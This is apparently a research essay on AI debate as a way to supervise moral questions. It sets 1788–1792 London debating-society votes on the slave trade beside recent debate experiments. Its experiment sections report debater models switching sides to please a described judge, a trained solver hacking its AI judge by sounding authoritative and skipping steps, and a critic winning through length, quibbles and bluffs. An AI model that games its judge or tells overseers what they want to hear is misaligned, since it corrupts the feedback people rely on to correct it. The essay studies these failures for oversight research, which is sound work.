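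Moral arguments are often not independent. An abolitionist could describe the crowding on the ships, the whippings on the plantations and the separation of families, but all three arguments depend on the premise that the suffering of Africans matters as much as anyone else's. A judge who doubts that premise will discount all three, and the third will add little to the first. It's also unclear what the correct starting odds would be for a moral question. In the model they are the real frequencies of different worlds, and nobody has a record of how often practices like slavery turn out to be wrong.

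### What London audiences decided

Between 1788 and 1792, several thousand Londoners may have judged debates about the slave trade. Andrew's *Introduction* (1994) to the collection describes for-profit debating societies with audiences of 400 to 1,200 men and women of mixed rank. Entry often cost sixpence. A debate could last several evenings before the audience voted, and many notices give no result. The slave-trade votes below come from Andrew, except the last, which comes from British History Online's *London debates* (1994), the web edition of the same collection.

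| Date | Society | Question, in brief | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Feb 1788 | School of Eloquence | Can justice, Christianity, policy or humanity justify the trade? | Against the trade |
| 6 Mar 1788 | Coachmakers Hall | Would total abolition suit Britain's political and commercial interests? | No, by a majority |
| 25 Sep 1788 | Coachmakers Hall | Can an advocate of the trade be a real friend of British liberty? | No |
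| 14 May 1789 | Coachmakers Hall | Would abolition be mistaken humanity and highly injurious to the country? | Almost unanimous for abolition |
| 19 May 1791 | Coachmakers Hall | Would abolition or continuance do more for commerce and national dignity? | Almost unanimous for abolition |
| 12 Jan 1792 | Coachmakers Hall | Is it a duty to give up West Indian produce until the slave trade ends? | Almost unanimous that it is |

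The audiences that voted in February and March 1788 were answering different questions, so their verdicts don't necessarily conflict. Someone can think the trade unjust and also think that ending it would cost the country money. The March majority may even have been right, given Drescher's view of what abolition cost. The wording of a debate question matters a great deal because a verdict on whether a practice pays can easily be mistaken for a verdict on whether it is right.

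Coachmakers Hall then moved from a majority against abolition to near unanimity for it in fourteen months, on questions that still mentioned the country's interests. Abolition had hardly become cheaper, since the slave system was still expanding. More probably, different people were attending, or the audience had begun to care about different things. If abolition really was costly, anyone who persuaded the hall in 1791 that it would be good for commerce won the vote for the right side with a false claim. A training process that bases rewards on the verdict would reinforce that claim along with the conclusion.

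There is also slight evidence that some judges heard the case for abolition and were not persuaded. At Coachmakers Hall on 14 February 1788, most speakers seemed to favor abolition. On 28 February, one side pleaded for the extension of freedom, while the other professed an equal love of humanity but warned that trade would be ruined for no real benefit to the slaves. Three weeks after the 14 February debate, the majority voted the other way. The warning about trade may have decided the vote, and it deserved consideration on a question about commerce.

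The audiences were judging more than words. At the School of Eloquence, an African man spoke from his own experience of the trade. A woman also spoke, which according to the notice had never happened in a debating society before, though other societies had admitted women speakers for years. *'An Absurd Rage for Public Speaking' (2024)* is about an abolitionist known only as the "Fair Orator", who addressed hundreds of Londoners on 11 May 1789, the night before Parliament's first debate on ending the trade. In January 1792, a speaker at Coachmakers Hall held up an iron mask of the kind slaveholders used as punishment.

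### What a chosen audience can show

People who paid to hear a debate about the slave trade were not a representative sample of the public. Suppose that 40% of Londoners opposed the trade and were three times as likely as everyone else to buy a ticket. Two-thirds of the audience would then have opposed it before anyone spoke. Measuring whether a debate changed minds would have required counting votes both before and after it, and the notices record no such count.

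The contests were often uneven too. On 7 May 1789, a week before the near-unanimous vote, only one speaker at Coachmakers Hall opposed abolition, though Andrew quotes a notice praising his fluency and reasoning. AI debate, by contrast, guarantees an equally able opponent who gains by winning. Before the vote of January 1792, doorkeepers handed out a free pamphlet at the request of members of the abolition committee. Most of the recorded verdicts come from advertisements the managers placed to sell seats for the following week.

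We can partly check the audiences' reliability against their other votes. In May 1788, a majority at Coachmakers Hall thought it disgraceful to deny Catholics liberties that Methodists and other Protestant groups enjoyed. In November, the same hall voted against giving every Christian denomination an equal share of civil liberty. The wording differed, and the audience may have too, but a judge who reverses a principle within six months would give inconsistent rewards.

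London's debating societies also voted on animal magnetism, a question that had a fairly well-established answer. Animal magnetism was a supposed method of healing by an invisible force, and a report by Benjamin Franklin had dismissed it as a fraud. In September 1789 one of its practitioners, a Dr. Yeldall, demonstrated his apparatus to the society called City Debates, and the audience declared almost unanimously that his practice rested on sound philosophy. Five weeks later the Westminster Forum voted against the magnetizers. A near-unanimous vote in a London hall could therefore reflect a good performance, and the near-unanimous votes against slavery deserve the same suspicion. The case also suggests that a judge should be somewhat reluctant to be persuaded. A judge who starts every question at even odds will side with any claim that has a 4-to-1 case behind it, whether the claim is about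 the slave trade or animal magnetism.

Even so, the votes show that people of the time could recognize the case against slavery when they heard it. In February 1788, nineteen years before Parliament outlawed the trade, hundreds of Londoners heard both sides and voted against it. Parliament heard the argument as well. The printed *Debate on a Motion for the Abolition of the Slave-Trade*, from April 1792, opens with members of the Commons presenting a great number of petitions. By then, debaters at Coachmakers Hall had spent several evenings on whether the merchants, the consumers of sugar and rum, or the House of Commons that had refused to end the trade was most criminal.

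But these audiences met after the American war and the founding of the abolition society in 1787, so they may already have been at 1 to 2, or well past it. We can't tell from the notices how a London audience would have voted in 1750, which is what a skeptic about debate would most want to know.

The debating societies' other moral verdicts suggest that being right about the slave trade didn't make them right about other practices. In January 1788, the Westminster Forum decided that some crimes besides murder deserved death. In December, Coachmakers Hall decided that women could not acquire as much wisdom and knowledge as men, less than three months after it had ruled that no friend of liberty could defend the slave trade. A system trained on that year's verdicts would have learned to condemn the slave trade and, if the Forum's verdict covered theft, to defend hanging thieves. Its rewards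 would not have indicated that one lesson was better than the other.

### What training to win selects for

So far the arguments have been fixed and only the judges have varied. Training changes the arguments, because it reinforces whatever wins. Suppose that an argument's score with a judge is the sum of two things: its soundness, and its appeal, meaning everything else that makes it persuasive, such as flattery, familiarity or a good story. Suppose also that soundness and appeal are independent of each other, and that both follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero. Then the expected soundness of an argument with a given score is

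expected soundness = score × var(soundness) / (var(soundness) + var(appeal))

where var is the variance, a measure of how widely a quantity differs from one argument to another. If soundness and appeal vary equally, half of a high score is soundness on average. If the variance of appeal is three times as large, only a quarter is.

Suppose training amounts to trying 1,000 arguments and keeping the one with the highest score, with soundness and appeal both measured in standard deviations of soundness. If the two have equal variances, the winner has an expected soundness of about 2.3 and an expected appeal of about 2.3. If the variance of appeal is three times as large, the winner's expected soundness falls to about 1.6 and its expected appeal rises to about 4.9. A judge who saw only soundness would have picked an argument with a soundness of about 3.2. In this model, training to win still makes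 arguments sounder than average, but when appeal varies more than soundness, it increases appeal much more. Someone who reads the winning argument can't tell from its score how much of each it contains.

Supporters of debate have a good reply: the opponent can expose empty appeal. If Alice wins sympathy with a touching story that proves nothing, Bob gains by pointing that out. In consultancy, where one AI argues alone, nobody else has this incentive. If Bob's replies reduced the variance of appeal from three times that of soundness to an equal amount, soundness would account for half of a high score instead of a quarter. Abolitionists exposed the weakness of the respectable-sounding just-war defense of slavery by asking which war justified it.

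Exposing a flaw in an argument works when the judge can see the flaw once someone points it out. A shared prejudice makes that harder, because an argument that fits the prejudice seems like good sense to the judge. If Bob had told the audience of December 1788 that the case against women's capacities persuaded them only because they had always believed it, some might have reconsidered, but others would have felt insulted. Debaters can use the same tactic against sound arguments. In the question they sent to Coachmakers Hall in 1789, merchants described abolition as yielding to "mistaken Humanity", which encouraged the audience to dismiss a correct moral response as a trick of feeling. That audience didn't dismiss it, but another might have.

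Prejudice also breaks the assumption that soundness and appeal are independent. The soundest arguments on behalf of a despised group may be the ones the judge least wants to hear. If soundness and appeal have covariance c, the fraction in the formula becomes (var(soundness) + c) / (var(soundness) + var(appeal) + 2c). When appeal has three times the variance of soundness, a correlation of about −0.58 makes the fraction zero, so a high score does not predict soundness. With a stronger negative correlation, the arguments that win are on average less sound than the ones that lose.

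A prejudiced community usually holds other beliefs that a clever opponent can use against the prejudice. Londoners were proud of their liberties, so abolitionists asked whether a free people could trade in slaves. Londoners were also Christians, and the School of Eloquence asked what Christianity allowed. On women's abilities, audiences in different halls reached different verdicts. In March 1788, a society that allowed women to speak in veils voted that women deserved university honors, the vote and seats in Parliament, though the notice praised the evening's "pleasantry", so some of those present may not have taken it seriously. A skilled enough debater might have used beliefs like these to persuade many audiences of the right answer where the plain argument failed.

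However, such a debater has to keep looking for a winning argument while it is losing. If the first hundred attempts to challenge a shared prejudice lose, training makes the next attempt less likely, and since both sides are copies of one model, neither will keep trying. The model may come to argue only about matters on which the judge can be persuaded. A supervisor who later read its debates about women's education would find two able speakers disagreeing over cost and curriculum, with no sign that anyone had ever questioned the prejudice they shared.

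## What have experiments found about judges deciding debates?

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether debaters adapt to a judge's prejudices by describing the judge to the debaters and seeing which side they chose. The debates were on moral and other subjective questions, while other experiments have used questions of fact or mathematics, so this experiment is the closest anyone has come to testing debate on morals.

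### Debates on moral questions

Carro and colleagues started with 300 questions. Most asked about short moral scenarios, such as whether a personal trainer should claim more certifications than they have. Others asked for opinions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. The researchers asked four AI models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each question five times and took each model's most common answer as its prior view. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145.

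Before some of the debates, the researchers told a model to persuade the judge and let it choose which side to defend. They described a judge whose character conflicted with the model's own view. For instance, a model that put duty above retribution might face a vindictive judge who favored vigilante justice. All four models often switched to the side that would suit the judge, but they rarely switched without a description. Switching makes sense for a model told to win, and training on verdicts similarly pushes a model to win.

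The real judge was a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, told to be objective. When both debaters spoke at once, o3 won 80% of its debates against Gemini 2.0 Flash, 69% against GPT-4o and 61% against Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 4 won 63% against Gemini and 56% against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 56% against Gemini. Each model argued both sides of every question, so o3's lead didn't come from getting the easier side.

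All four models were also more persuasive when they defended their own prior view. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the assumption that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. But the judge may have shared those views. It ruled on 24 versions of each question's debate, which varied the debaters and the order of arguments, and chose the same answer in 84.5% of them on average. The researchers infer that its prior beliefs influenced its rulings a good deal. If AI models tend to share moral views, a debater that defended its own view was often defending the judge's too, so its success is weak evidence that honesty helps a debater win. Separating the two explanations would require measuring the judge's views beforehand, which the researchers suggest for future work.

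A judge that recognizes the right answer no matter who defends it would be as consistent as a judge that ignores the arguments. The researchers had no answer key, so they couldn't tell the two apart, and the study gives no accuracy figure.

The researchers also had another model, GPT-5, compare pairs of arguments that the same debater had written about the same question, one for its prior view and one against, without telling GPT-5 which was which. GPT-5 more often chose the argument against the debater's prior view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence, even though the debaters were less persuasive on that side. Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a view one doesn't hold takes more elaborate work, as lying does for people, but they are unsure whether this applies to AI. Clarity and plentiful evidence can make an argument more appealing even when its reasoning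 is flawed.

When the debaters took turns, the judge favored whoever spoke second. In five of the six pairings, the advantage was far larger than chance would explain. Kovařík and Carey proposed treating such sensitivity to speaking order as a warning that verdicts are not tracking the truth. Their check doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so it is one of the few that developers can use on moral questions.

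### Judges who start with the wrong belief

Experiments on factual questions can show whether debate makes judges more accurate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* summarizes the early ones. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about stories they hadn't read in full. In 2023 and 2024, debate did better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but results were mixed without that advantage. More recent studies have examined people who begin with mistaken beliefs, which is the closest experiments on factual questions can get to testing prejudiced judges.

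For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited as judges 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics. Each judged several claims, such as "cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks". In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for and against the claim over three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question them. In a consultancy, a single copy defended one answer, which was correct in half of the cases. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

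Much of debate's advantage came from judges keeping answers that were already correct. Judges with mainstream views abandoned a correct answer in 8.6% of debates but in 22.9% of consultancies. When a lone consultant argued against their correct answer, they kept it 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for skeptics. Among skeptics, debate finished 4.7 percentage points ahead of consultancy, but a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five. In the published version of the study, Rahman and colleagues also tested claims about climate change, and put debate's overall lead over consultancy at between 4 and 10 percentage points.

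Debate was less effective at correcting confident mistakes. Judges who were at least 70% sure of a wrong answer changed it in a third of debates and slightly more often after consultancy, though that difference could be due to chance. This is discouraging for moral questions, on which people are often very sure of themselves.

The skeptics are also an imperfect stand-in for a prejudiced judge. Before the debates they were right 62.0% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the mainstream group, so a skeptical outlook led to few extra mistakes about these claims. By contrast, believing that the suffering of Africans matters less than that of Europeans can determine a person's whole judgment of the slave trade.

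The questions in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* depended more directly on a general belief. For example, participants first said whether they thought anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. People who think nobody has are more likely to believe that the United States only researched supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s, when it actually banned such flights. The researchers recruited 507 people, with similar numbers holding correct and incorrect general beliefs, and had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate the specific claims.

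In the main debate condition, 38 of the 92 judges (41.3%) were right before the debate and 53 (57.6%) were right afterwards. Nineteen corrected a mistake, and four gave up a right answer. In consultancy, where judges heard from a single adviser, accuracy did not improve (41 of 80 judges were right before and 39 after), but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The improvement from debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the judges were still not very accurate. If 92 people had each answered by tossing a coin, the chance of 53 or more being right would have been about one in eleven. Among judges who began with the wrong general belief, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, so most of them still answered wrongly.

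Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same topic. Their accuracy was 50.6% before and 58.4% after. The researchers think debate's benefit may transfer to related questions, but this result is not statistically significant (p = 1.0), and they give a range of 49% to 67% for the second figure. Supervisors would need such transfer on moral questions, because they can't hold a debate about every case. For example, they would want a judge who had come to take a sow's distress seriously to take a hen's seriously too.

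### What voting added

The researchers also tested voting. They afterwards sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three, so the members never met. By majority vote, 31 groups (43.1%) were right before the debate and 45 (62.5%) after it. When each person's vote was weighted by their confidence, the number of groups that were right rose from 33 (45.8%) to 47 (65.3%). Both increases are statistically significant (p = 0.028), but they come from the same people, most of whom also appear in the study's other results.

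The groups gained about 19 percentage points, while their members gained about 13. Some such difference is to be expected, because voting exaggerates whatever tendency the members have. If three judges decide independently and each is right with probability p, the chance that the majority is right is

3p² − 2p³

With p at 0.6 this comes to about 65%, and with p at 0.4 about 35%. A debate that turns slightly unreliable judges into slightly reliable ones therefore helps a group more than one person. But if nearly everyone shares a prejudice, the group can do worse than a single judge. Suppose a debate raises each judge's chance of being right from 20% to 40%. The majority's chance rises more, from about 10% to 35%, but is still below the 40% chance of one judge deciding alone.

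Under weighted voting, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 86.1% in groups where most members began with the correct general belief. In groups where most began with the wrong belief, it rose from 19.4% to 44.4%, so they were still wrong more often than right.

Weighting by confidence works when confident people are more likely to be right. In this study, 74% of judges who reported confidence of at least 75 after the debate were correct, compared with 61% of all judges in the same sample. No one has shown that confident people are also more likely to be right about moral questions. In a separate condition, people talked in small groups after reading the debate, but this did not measurably improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

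A supervisor can also use an accuracy rate to judge how far to trust a verdict. If the two answers are equally likely to be correct before the debate, and judges are equally accurate whichever answer is correct, the odds that a verdict is right are accuracy / (1 − accuracy).

| Study | Method | Right before | Right after | Odds that the final verdict is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | 2.3 to 1 |
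| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% | 1.5 to 1 |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments* | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 1.4 to 1 |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments* | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 0.95 to 1 |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments* | Debate, majority of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | 1.7 to 1 |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments* | Debate, weighted vote of three | 45.8% | 65.3% | 1.9 to 1 |

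The two studies used different questions and different people, so the table doesn't show which did better. But even 2.3 to 1 is modest for a question whose answer experts can look up.

### Judges who defer, and judges that are machines

Judges may also agree with an AI system because they expect it to be right. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) examined this tendency with hard questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, but people who consulted it were right only 69% of the time. Others also read one argument for each answer and were right 73% of the time, which is not clearly different from the model's 75%.

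In the main experiment, 106 freelancers assessed GPT-4's answers to 48 questions over several weeks and could check them online. Half also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up. The suggestions gave them no overall advantage, and after their research both groups were more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones. Neither experiment tested a debate of several rounds, so neither shows that a full debate would fail. But Recchia and colleagues usefully recommend comparing any method of supervision with simply accepting the model's answer. On moral questions that comparison isn't available. If people agreed with an AI system more and more often, a developer could not tell whether they were supervising it well or had stopped supervising it.

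Counting correct verdicts can also hide bad judging. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, point out that most studies record whether the judge rejected a bad answer but not whether the judge found what was wrong with it. A judge who rejects a false proof because of its tone is still counted as correct. Voters at Coachmakers Hall in 1791 may also have reached the right verdict for the wrong reason, if they supported abolition because they thought it would be good for trade.

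In practice, AI models will probably do much of the judging. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports mixed results for them. After reading debates, GPT-5.2 improved its accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, whereas Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers instructed models to hold false beliefs, debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5% to 20.2%. The instructions told the models to stay in character and also to change their minds for good reasons, so some of their resistance to correction may come from following instructions.

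AI judges tended to conform when they discussed a debate with one another. In panels of seven copies of one model, 16.5% of the judges who were in the minority with a right answer gave it up, while only 8.6% of those in the minority with a wrong answer corrected it. In panels of different models, 11.1% of such judges gave up a right answer and 27.8% corrected a wrong one. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, so when they agree on a moral question, they may all be missing the same thing.

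### When the debaters train against the judge

The debaters in all these experiments were existing models that had not been trained to persuade these particular judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained debaters against a judge. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge's ratings supply the reward. The researchers used competition-style mathematics problems. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was weaker than the model being trained and did not change during training.

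In the ordinary version, Alice writes a solution and the judge decides whether her final answer is correct. In the debate version, the same model also plays Bob, who criticizes her solution before the judge decides. The judge votes eight times, and Alice and Bob are each rewarded by their share of the votes. If six votes go to Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. A third version rewards Alice according to an answer key, to show how well she could do with perfect supervision.

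Peak accuracy on problems outside the training set was 72.6% without Bob, 74.7% with him, and 77.3% with the answer key. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the ordinary method and the answer key. Two points is a small gain, and Kenton and colleagues put more weight on what happened after the peak. Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak with Bob, but without him it fell while her rewards kept rising.

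The fall was a case of judge hacking. Alice had learned to sound authoritative, skip steps and write as if someone had already approved her solution. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Bob made these tricks less effective, which is what supporters of debate hope an opponent will do.

But Bob could hack the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, his criticisms grew longer, and he soon won on almost every problem because the judge favored length. The researchers restored the balance by limiting him to between 50 and 150 words, though he may be unable to explain a subtle mistake in that space. They think debate training will probably produce judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

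Even with limits, Bob quibbled about the wording of problems as well as pointing out real gaps in Alice's reasoning, and by late in training he rarely conceded. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but the reward for winning overrode it. When the researchers weakened the judge further, Bob began bluffing and often succeeded, though letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), which Kenton and colleagues describe, solutions also became more accurate, but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections.

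In another test, the researchers used the answer key to train Bob to say whether a solution was right, and he learned to do it well. They then rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, and he improved only slowly. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was too stubborn or its votes too noisy. So even in mathematics, a system can recognize the truth and still have trouble persuading a particular judge of it, a problem Benezet and the early Quakers might have recognized from moral argument.

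### From facts and mathematics to morals

People benefited from debate, but most AI judges didn't. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* suggests this is because debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to revise a belief. The AI judges probably knew most of the facts already. If this is right, debate should be better at correcting a judge's figures on lameness in crated sows than at correcting a belief that the sows' suffering doesn't matter.

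The debaters must also know something the judge doesn't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that debate on code and logic problems helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Researchers can check this in mathematics by testing both, but on a moral question a developer would have to assume that the debaters understand the question better than the judge does.

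The judges' weaknesses probably carry over to moral debates more easily than the gains do, because a preference for long criticisms or for the last speaker has little to do with the subject. If anything, they should matter more there, since the judge can't work out the answer independently and discover that the longer criticism was wrong. Kenton and colleagues likewise expect AI judges to find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one when there is no objective answer to base the decision on.

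The evidence of stable training is also less reassuring for moral questions. The DeepMind judge could already tell right answers from wrong ones fairly well, and debate kept it from getting worse. If the judge had started out prejudiced, the same stability would have preserved the prejudice. The researchers also needed an answer key to see that accuracy was holding up. Moral questions have no such key, so a rising reward could mean either that Alice was learning to reason better or that she had found out what the judge liked to hear.

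In one test, Kenton and colleagues told Alice to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction, and Alice ended up about as accurate as before. They think this happened because solving the problem correctly was the easier way to win. With a prejudiced judge, the easier way to win may be to agree with the prejudice, as Carro's debaters often chose to do when they were told what their judge was like. Training to win, which made Alice honest about mathematics, could then teach an honest system to defend something wrong.

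## What do protest and experience teach that a debate transcript leaves out?

Slaveholders in the American South had heard the moral case against slavery many times before the Civil War, and most remained unmoved. In *Moral bias and corrective practices*, Elizabeth Anderson (2015) argues that moral argument achieved less than resistance that disrupted ordinary life, in which the oppressed took part, and practical trials of new ways of living. A judge who only reads arguments has no such resistance or trials to learn from.

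White abolitionists relied on the Golden Rule and on the equality of all people before God. According to Anderson, these principles did not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about how to apply them. Asking an owner to imagine himself enslaved failed for much the same reason. Looking for consistency between people's principles and their judgments of particular cases did not help either, because white abolitionists shared some of the racist, authoritarian and Biblical premises of slavery's defenders.

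Anderson blames unaccountable power for biased moral reasoning. Agnes Tam, who criticizes this idea in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, explains that people who can enforce their demands find it hard to tell what they want from what is right, and they bend the facts or the principles without noticing. One of Anderson's examples is Nicolas de Condorcet, a French Enlightenment philosopher who opposed slavery but wanted to end it gradually. He imagined that people freed at once would form mobs, take revenge and ruin the plantations, and that their former masters could teach them to use freedom responsibly. Yet he wanted women to have equal rights immediately. Anderson takes the difference as a sign of bias, because he admitted that slavery violated rights too, she says in the Examining Ethics podcast interview *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson*.

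A good opponent might have pointed out this inconsistency. But Condorcet could have replied that nobody feared revenge from women, and the argument would then have depended on an untested forecast.

### Answering to the people concerned

Anderson contrasts reasoning about people with answering the claims they make. A planter and a bishop discussing whether slavery is just are reasoning about the enslaved in the third person. An enslaved woman makes a claim in the second person when she tells her owner that he has no right to keep her, and he has to reply. She can reject his answer, and if he ignores her she can break his tools or run away. In a phrase Tam quotes, Anderson wants the powerless to make claims that the powerful "cannot ignore or dismiss but must address in their own terms".

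Hearing such claims can change what people conclude, as well as how strongly they feel about it. White abolitionists tended to describe slavery as cruelty and deprivation, and thought whites owed the enslaved sympathy and protection. Black abolitionists corrected them by demanding dignity and full political and legal rights. The actions of enslaved people who freed themselves or served in wars were also evidence against the claim that the enslaved were unfit for freedom.

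Anderson thinks the powerful seldom listen until someone disrupts their routine. Southern defenders of segregation, she told Examining Ethics, would happily have let people talk forever. Boycotts, strikes and crowds in the streets made that impossible. Earlier, in the French Caribbean and the American South, enslaved people had forced the authorities to notice how badly masters behaved by escaping and breaking tools. The authorities granted them limited rights, such as Saturday afternoons off and a formal way to complain.

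But disruption may change what people do without improving their moral judgment. Anderson says that Northern businesses pressed the owners of Southern department stores to desegregate because the publicity was bad for business. Those owners may have learned nothing about equality. People can also use the same methods for bad causes. Anderson (2014), in *Interview by Simon Cushing*, agrees that social movements are not progressive in themselves, and asks whether a movement corrects the biases of the powerful. That is a sensible test, but opponents often disagree about which of them is powerful.

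Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, proposes judging a moral change by the process that produced it, so that we don't assume our present views are right. She compares methods for reducing bias to placebo-controlled trials, which make a conclusion more reliable without guaranteeing its truth. Debate is also a method for reducing bias, but it may leave unchallenged a bias that the judge shares with the powerful.

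The judge also reasons entirely in the third person. The debaters address the judge, who may question them, but nobody affected by the verdict can demand an explanation from the judge. Anderson calls imagining a choice "simulated deliberation" and trusts it less than deliberating about a choice one actually faces, though even that often ends in regret. A judge who reads about the sow crate but keeps no pigs and won't have to live with the ruling is engaged in simulated deliberation.

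Holding a debate can itself concede something to the wrong side. Frederick Douglass, an abolitionist who had escaped from slavery, refused in a July 1852 speech to argue that slavery was wrong. "Where all is plain there is nothing to be argued," he said. Yaure (2018), in *Deliberation and Emancipation*, finds a reason for this refusal in the writings of Douglass and Martin Delany, another Black abolitionist. Defenders of slavery could treat who belonged to the moral community as an open question, then use their power over the people concerned to determine the answer. They could also refuse to hear a Black speaker on that question, on the grounds that giving him a say would already assume he belonged.

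Douglass thought people could respond by declaring that they belong to the moral community. Delany doubted that listeners would hear such a declaration as more than another premise, and a debate transcript reduces it to roughly that. The woman's "you have no right to keep me" becomes Bob's statement that enslaved people object to their treatment, which the judge can weigh against the price of cotton. Yaure allows that arguing with prejudice may still be worthwhile where it would weaken the prejudice. But a debate gives Alice and Bob equal time to argue over whether a group counts morally, and rewards Alice if she persuades the judge that it doesn't.

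### Finding out by living differently

Anderson's other method is the experiment in living, in which people live under a different moral rule and find out whether they can accept the results. She takes it from John Dewey, the American pragmatist, who treated value judgments as hypotheses. Michael Fuerstein explains in *Democratic Experiments* that testing a value judgment means learning what it takes to put the value into practice and how that affects everything else people care about. Until someone tries it, people can only argue about what these consequences will be.

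Emancipation tested a common assumption that, without coercion, freed people would work only as much as they needed to survive. As Fuerstein summarizes Anderson's account, experience showed that economic incentives could get people to work productively enough. This also undermined the belief that Black people were lazy by nature, which had been much of the basis for the prediction.

But people disagreed about what the results meant. Tam reports that whites saw falling food production and the freed people's refusal to work long hours as signs that they weren't capable of freedom. On Anderson's reading, the freed people were growing a wider range of crops for themselves, recovering from injuries and spending time with their families. If production fell, the trial was not a clear economic success. It did show that the planters had been wrong about why people worked, but observers would have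 had to ask the workers to learn this.

For this reason, Anderson wants the people affected to help design and interpret the experiments. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014) looks at Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, where freed people contested the terms of their work. Anderson argues that in each case they ended up with more freedom than many white abolitionists would have given them based on moral principles alone.

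Fuerstein thinks experience also changes people's feelings. American courts ordered school desegregation in 1954 against massive opposition, which diminished only over many years. Support for same-sex marriage became widespread only after a series of victories in courts and legislatures. In both cases reformers had failed to persuade their opponents, so they used what power they had, and more people came to agree afterwards. Fuerstein thinks this happened because laws and customs shape our relationships with other people, and through those relationships we learn to respond to their concerns.

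The order of events doesn't prove this. Opposition to desegregation might have faded as older opponents died, and the reformers must have persuaded some people beforehand to win. Fuerstein's account still raises a difficulty for debate. If he is right, a judge in 1953 might have ruled against desegregation, lived with it for twenty years, and then ruled for it after rereading the same transcript. The first verdict would have depended on sympathies that desegregation later changed.

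### Groups that cannot protest

Anderson writes, in a passage Tam quotes, that the powerful "won't really listen to reason" until they can no longer routinely enforce their desires. She adds that the oppressed "must actively participate" in the resistance. If both conditions were always necessary, animals, small children and future generations could never gain protection, because they can't organize. Yet many countries have laws against animal cruelty and laws protecting children and the environment. People passed these laws on behalf of others, at least partly because they had reflected on what they owed them. Reflection may also have an advantage over protest, since a good argument should be easier to make for a true conclusion than for a false one, while people can use protest tactics such as roadblocks for any cause.

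This refutes the claim that a group must always win its own protection. Tam's objection to Anderson's British example also counts against it. Parliament outlawed the slave trade even though enslaved people in the colonies had no equal or direct part in the British movement, whose members were mostly white Britons. The African man who spoke at the School of Eloquence was an exception, and the Caribbean revolts put pressure on Britain from outside the movement. Anderson's evidence also comes largely from the history of slavery, which is a narrow basis for a general law.

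Her claim still holds in a more limited form. People's reflection on a practice is less reliable when they benefit from it. In many countries the law protects dogs much better than pigs, although pigs can suffer too. An obvious explanation is that people live with dogs and eat pigs.

Advocates can also misunderstand those they speak for, as white abolitionists did when they offered pity instead of rights. Black abolitionists could correct them. A sow can't correct her advocates, but her behavior can give some evidence. If sows given the choice kept leaving the crate for a roomier pen, that would count against any claim that they were content in the crate. Future people can't provide even this kind of evidence. Debate might therefore do more for groups without a voice than for groups that can speak for themselves, since reflection is nearly all that can help them. But a judge who cares little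 about these groups will face no resistance after ruling against them.

### What fits into a transcript

Debaters can use much of what protest and experience have already brought to light:

- **Testimony.** Bob can quote a survivor's account of a slave ship, and if he quotes it selectively, Alice can supply the rest.
- **What people did.** Defenders of slavery claimed that the enslaved were better off than Northern wage workers. Anderson replies that people kept escaping to the North, while no stream of free workers went south asking to become slaves. Bob could win the point with this fact, but only because people had risked escaping.
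- **The results of past trials.** Bob can set the freed people's explanation of a fall in production beside the planters' explanation.

Some things will be missing however long the debate lasts:

- **Having to answer the claimant.** The judge can read a complaint, but the person who made it can't reject the judge's reply or make it costly to ignore.
- **The outcome of a trial nobody has made.** The debaters can only forecast it. A judge could rule that someone should run the trial first, but training needs a reward now, and the result might take years.
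- **A lasting change in whom the judge feels for.** A moving story may affect the judge for an evening, which is different from years of working beside someone.

### The same blind spot in every answer

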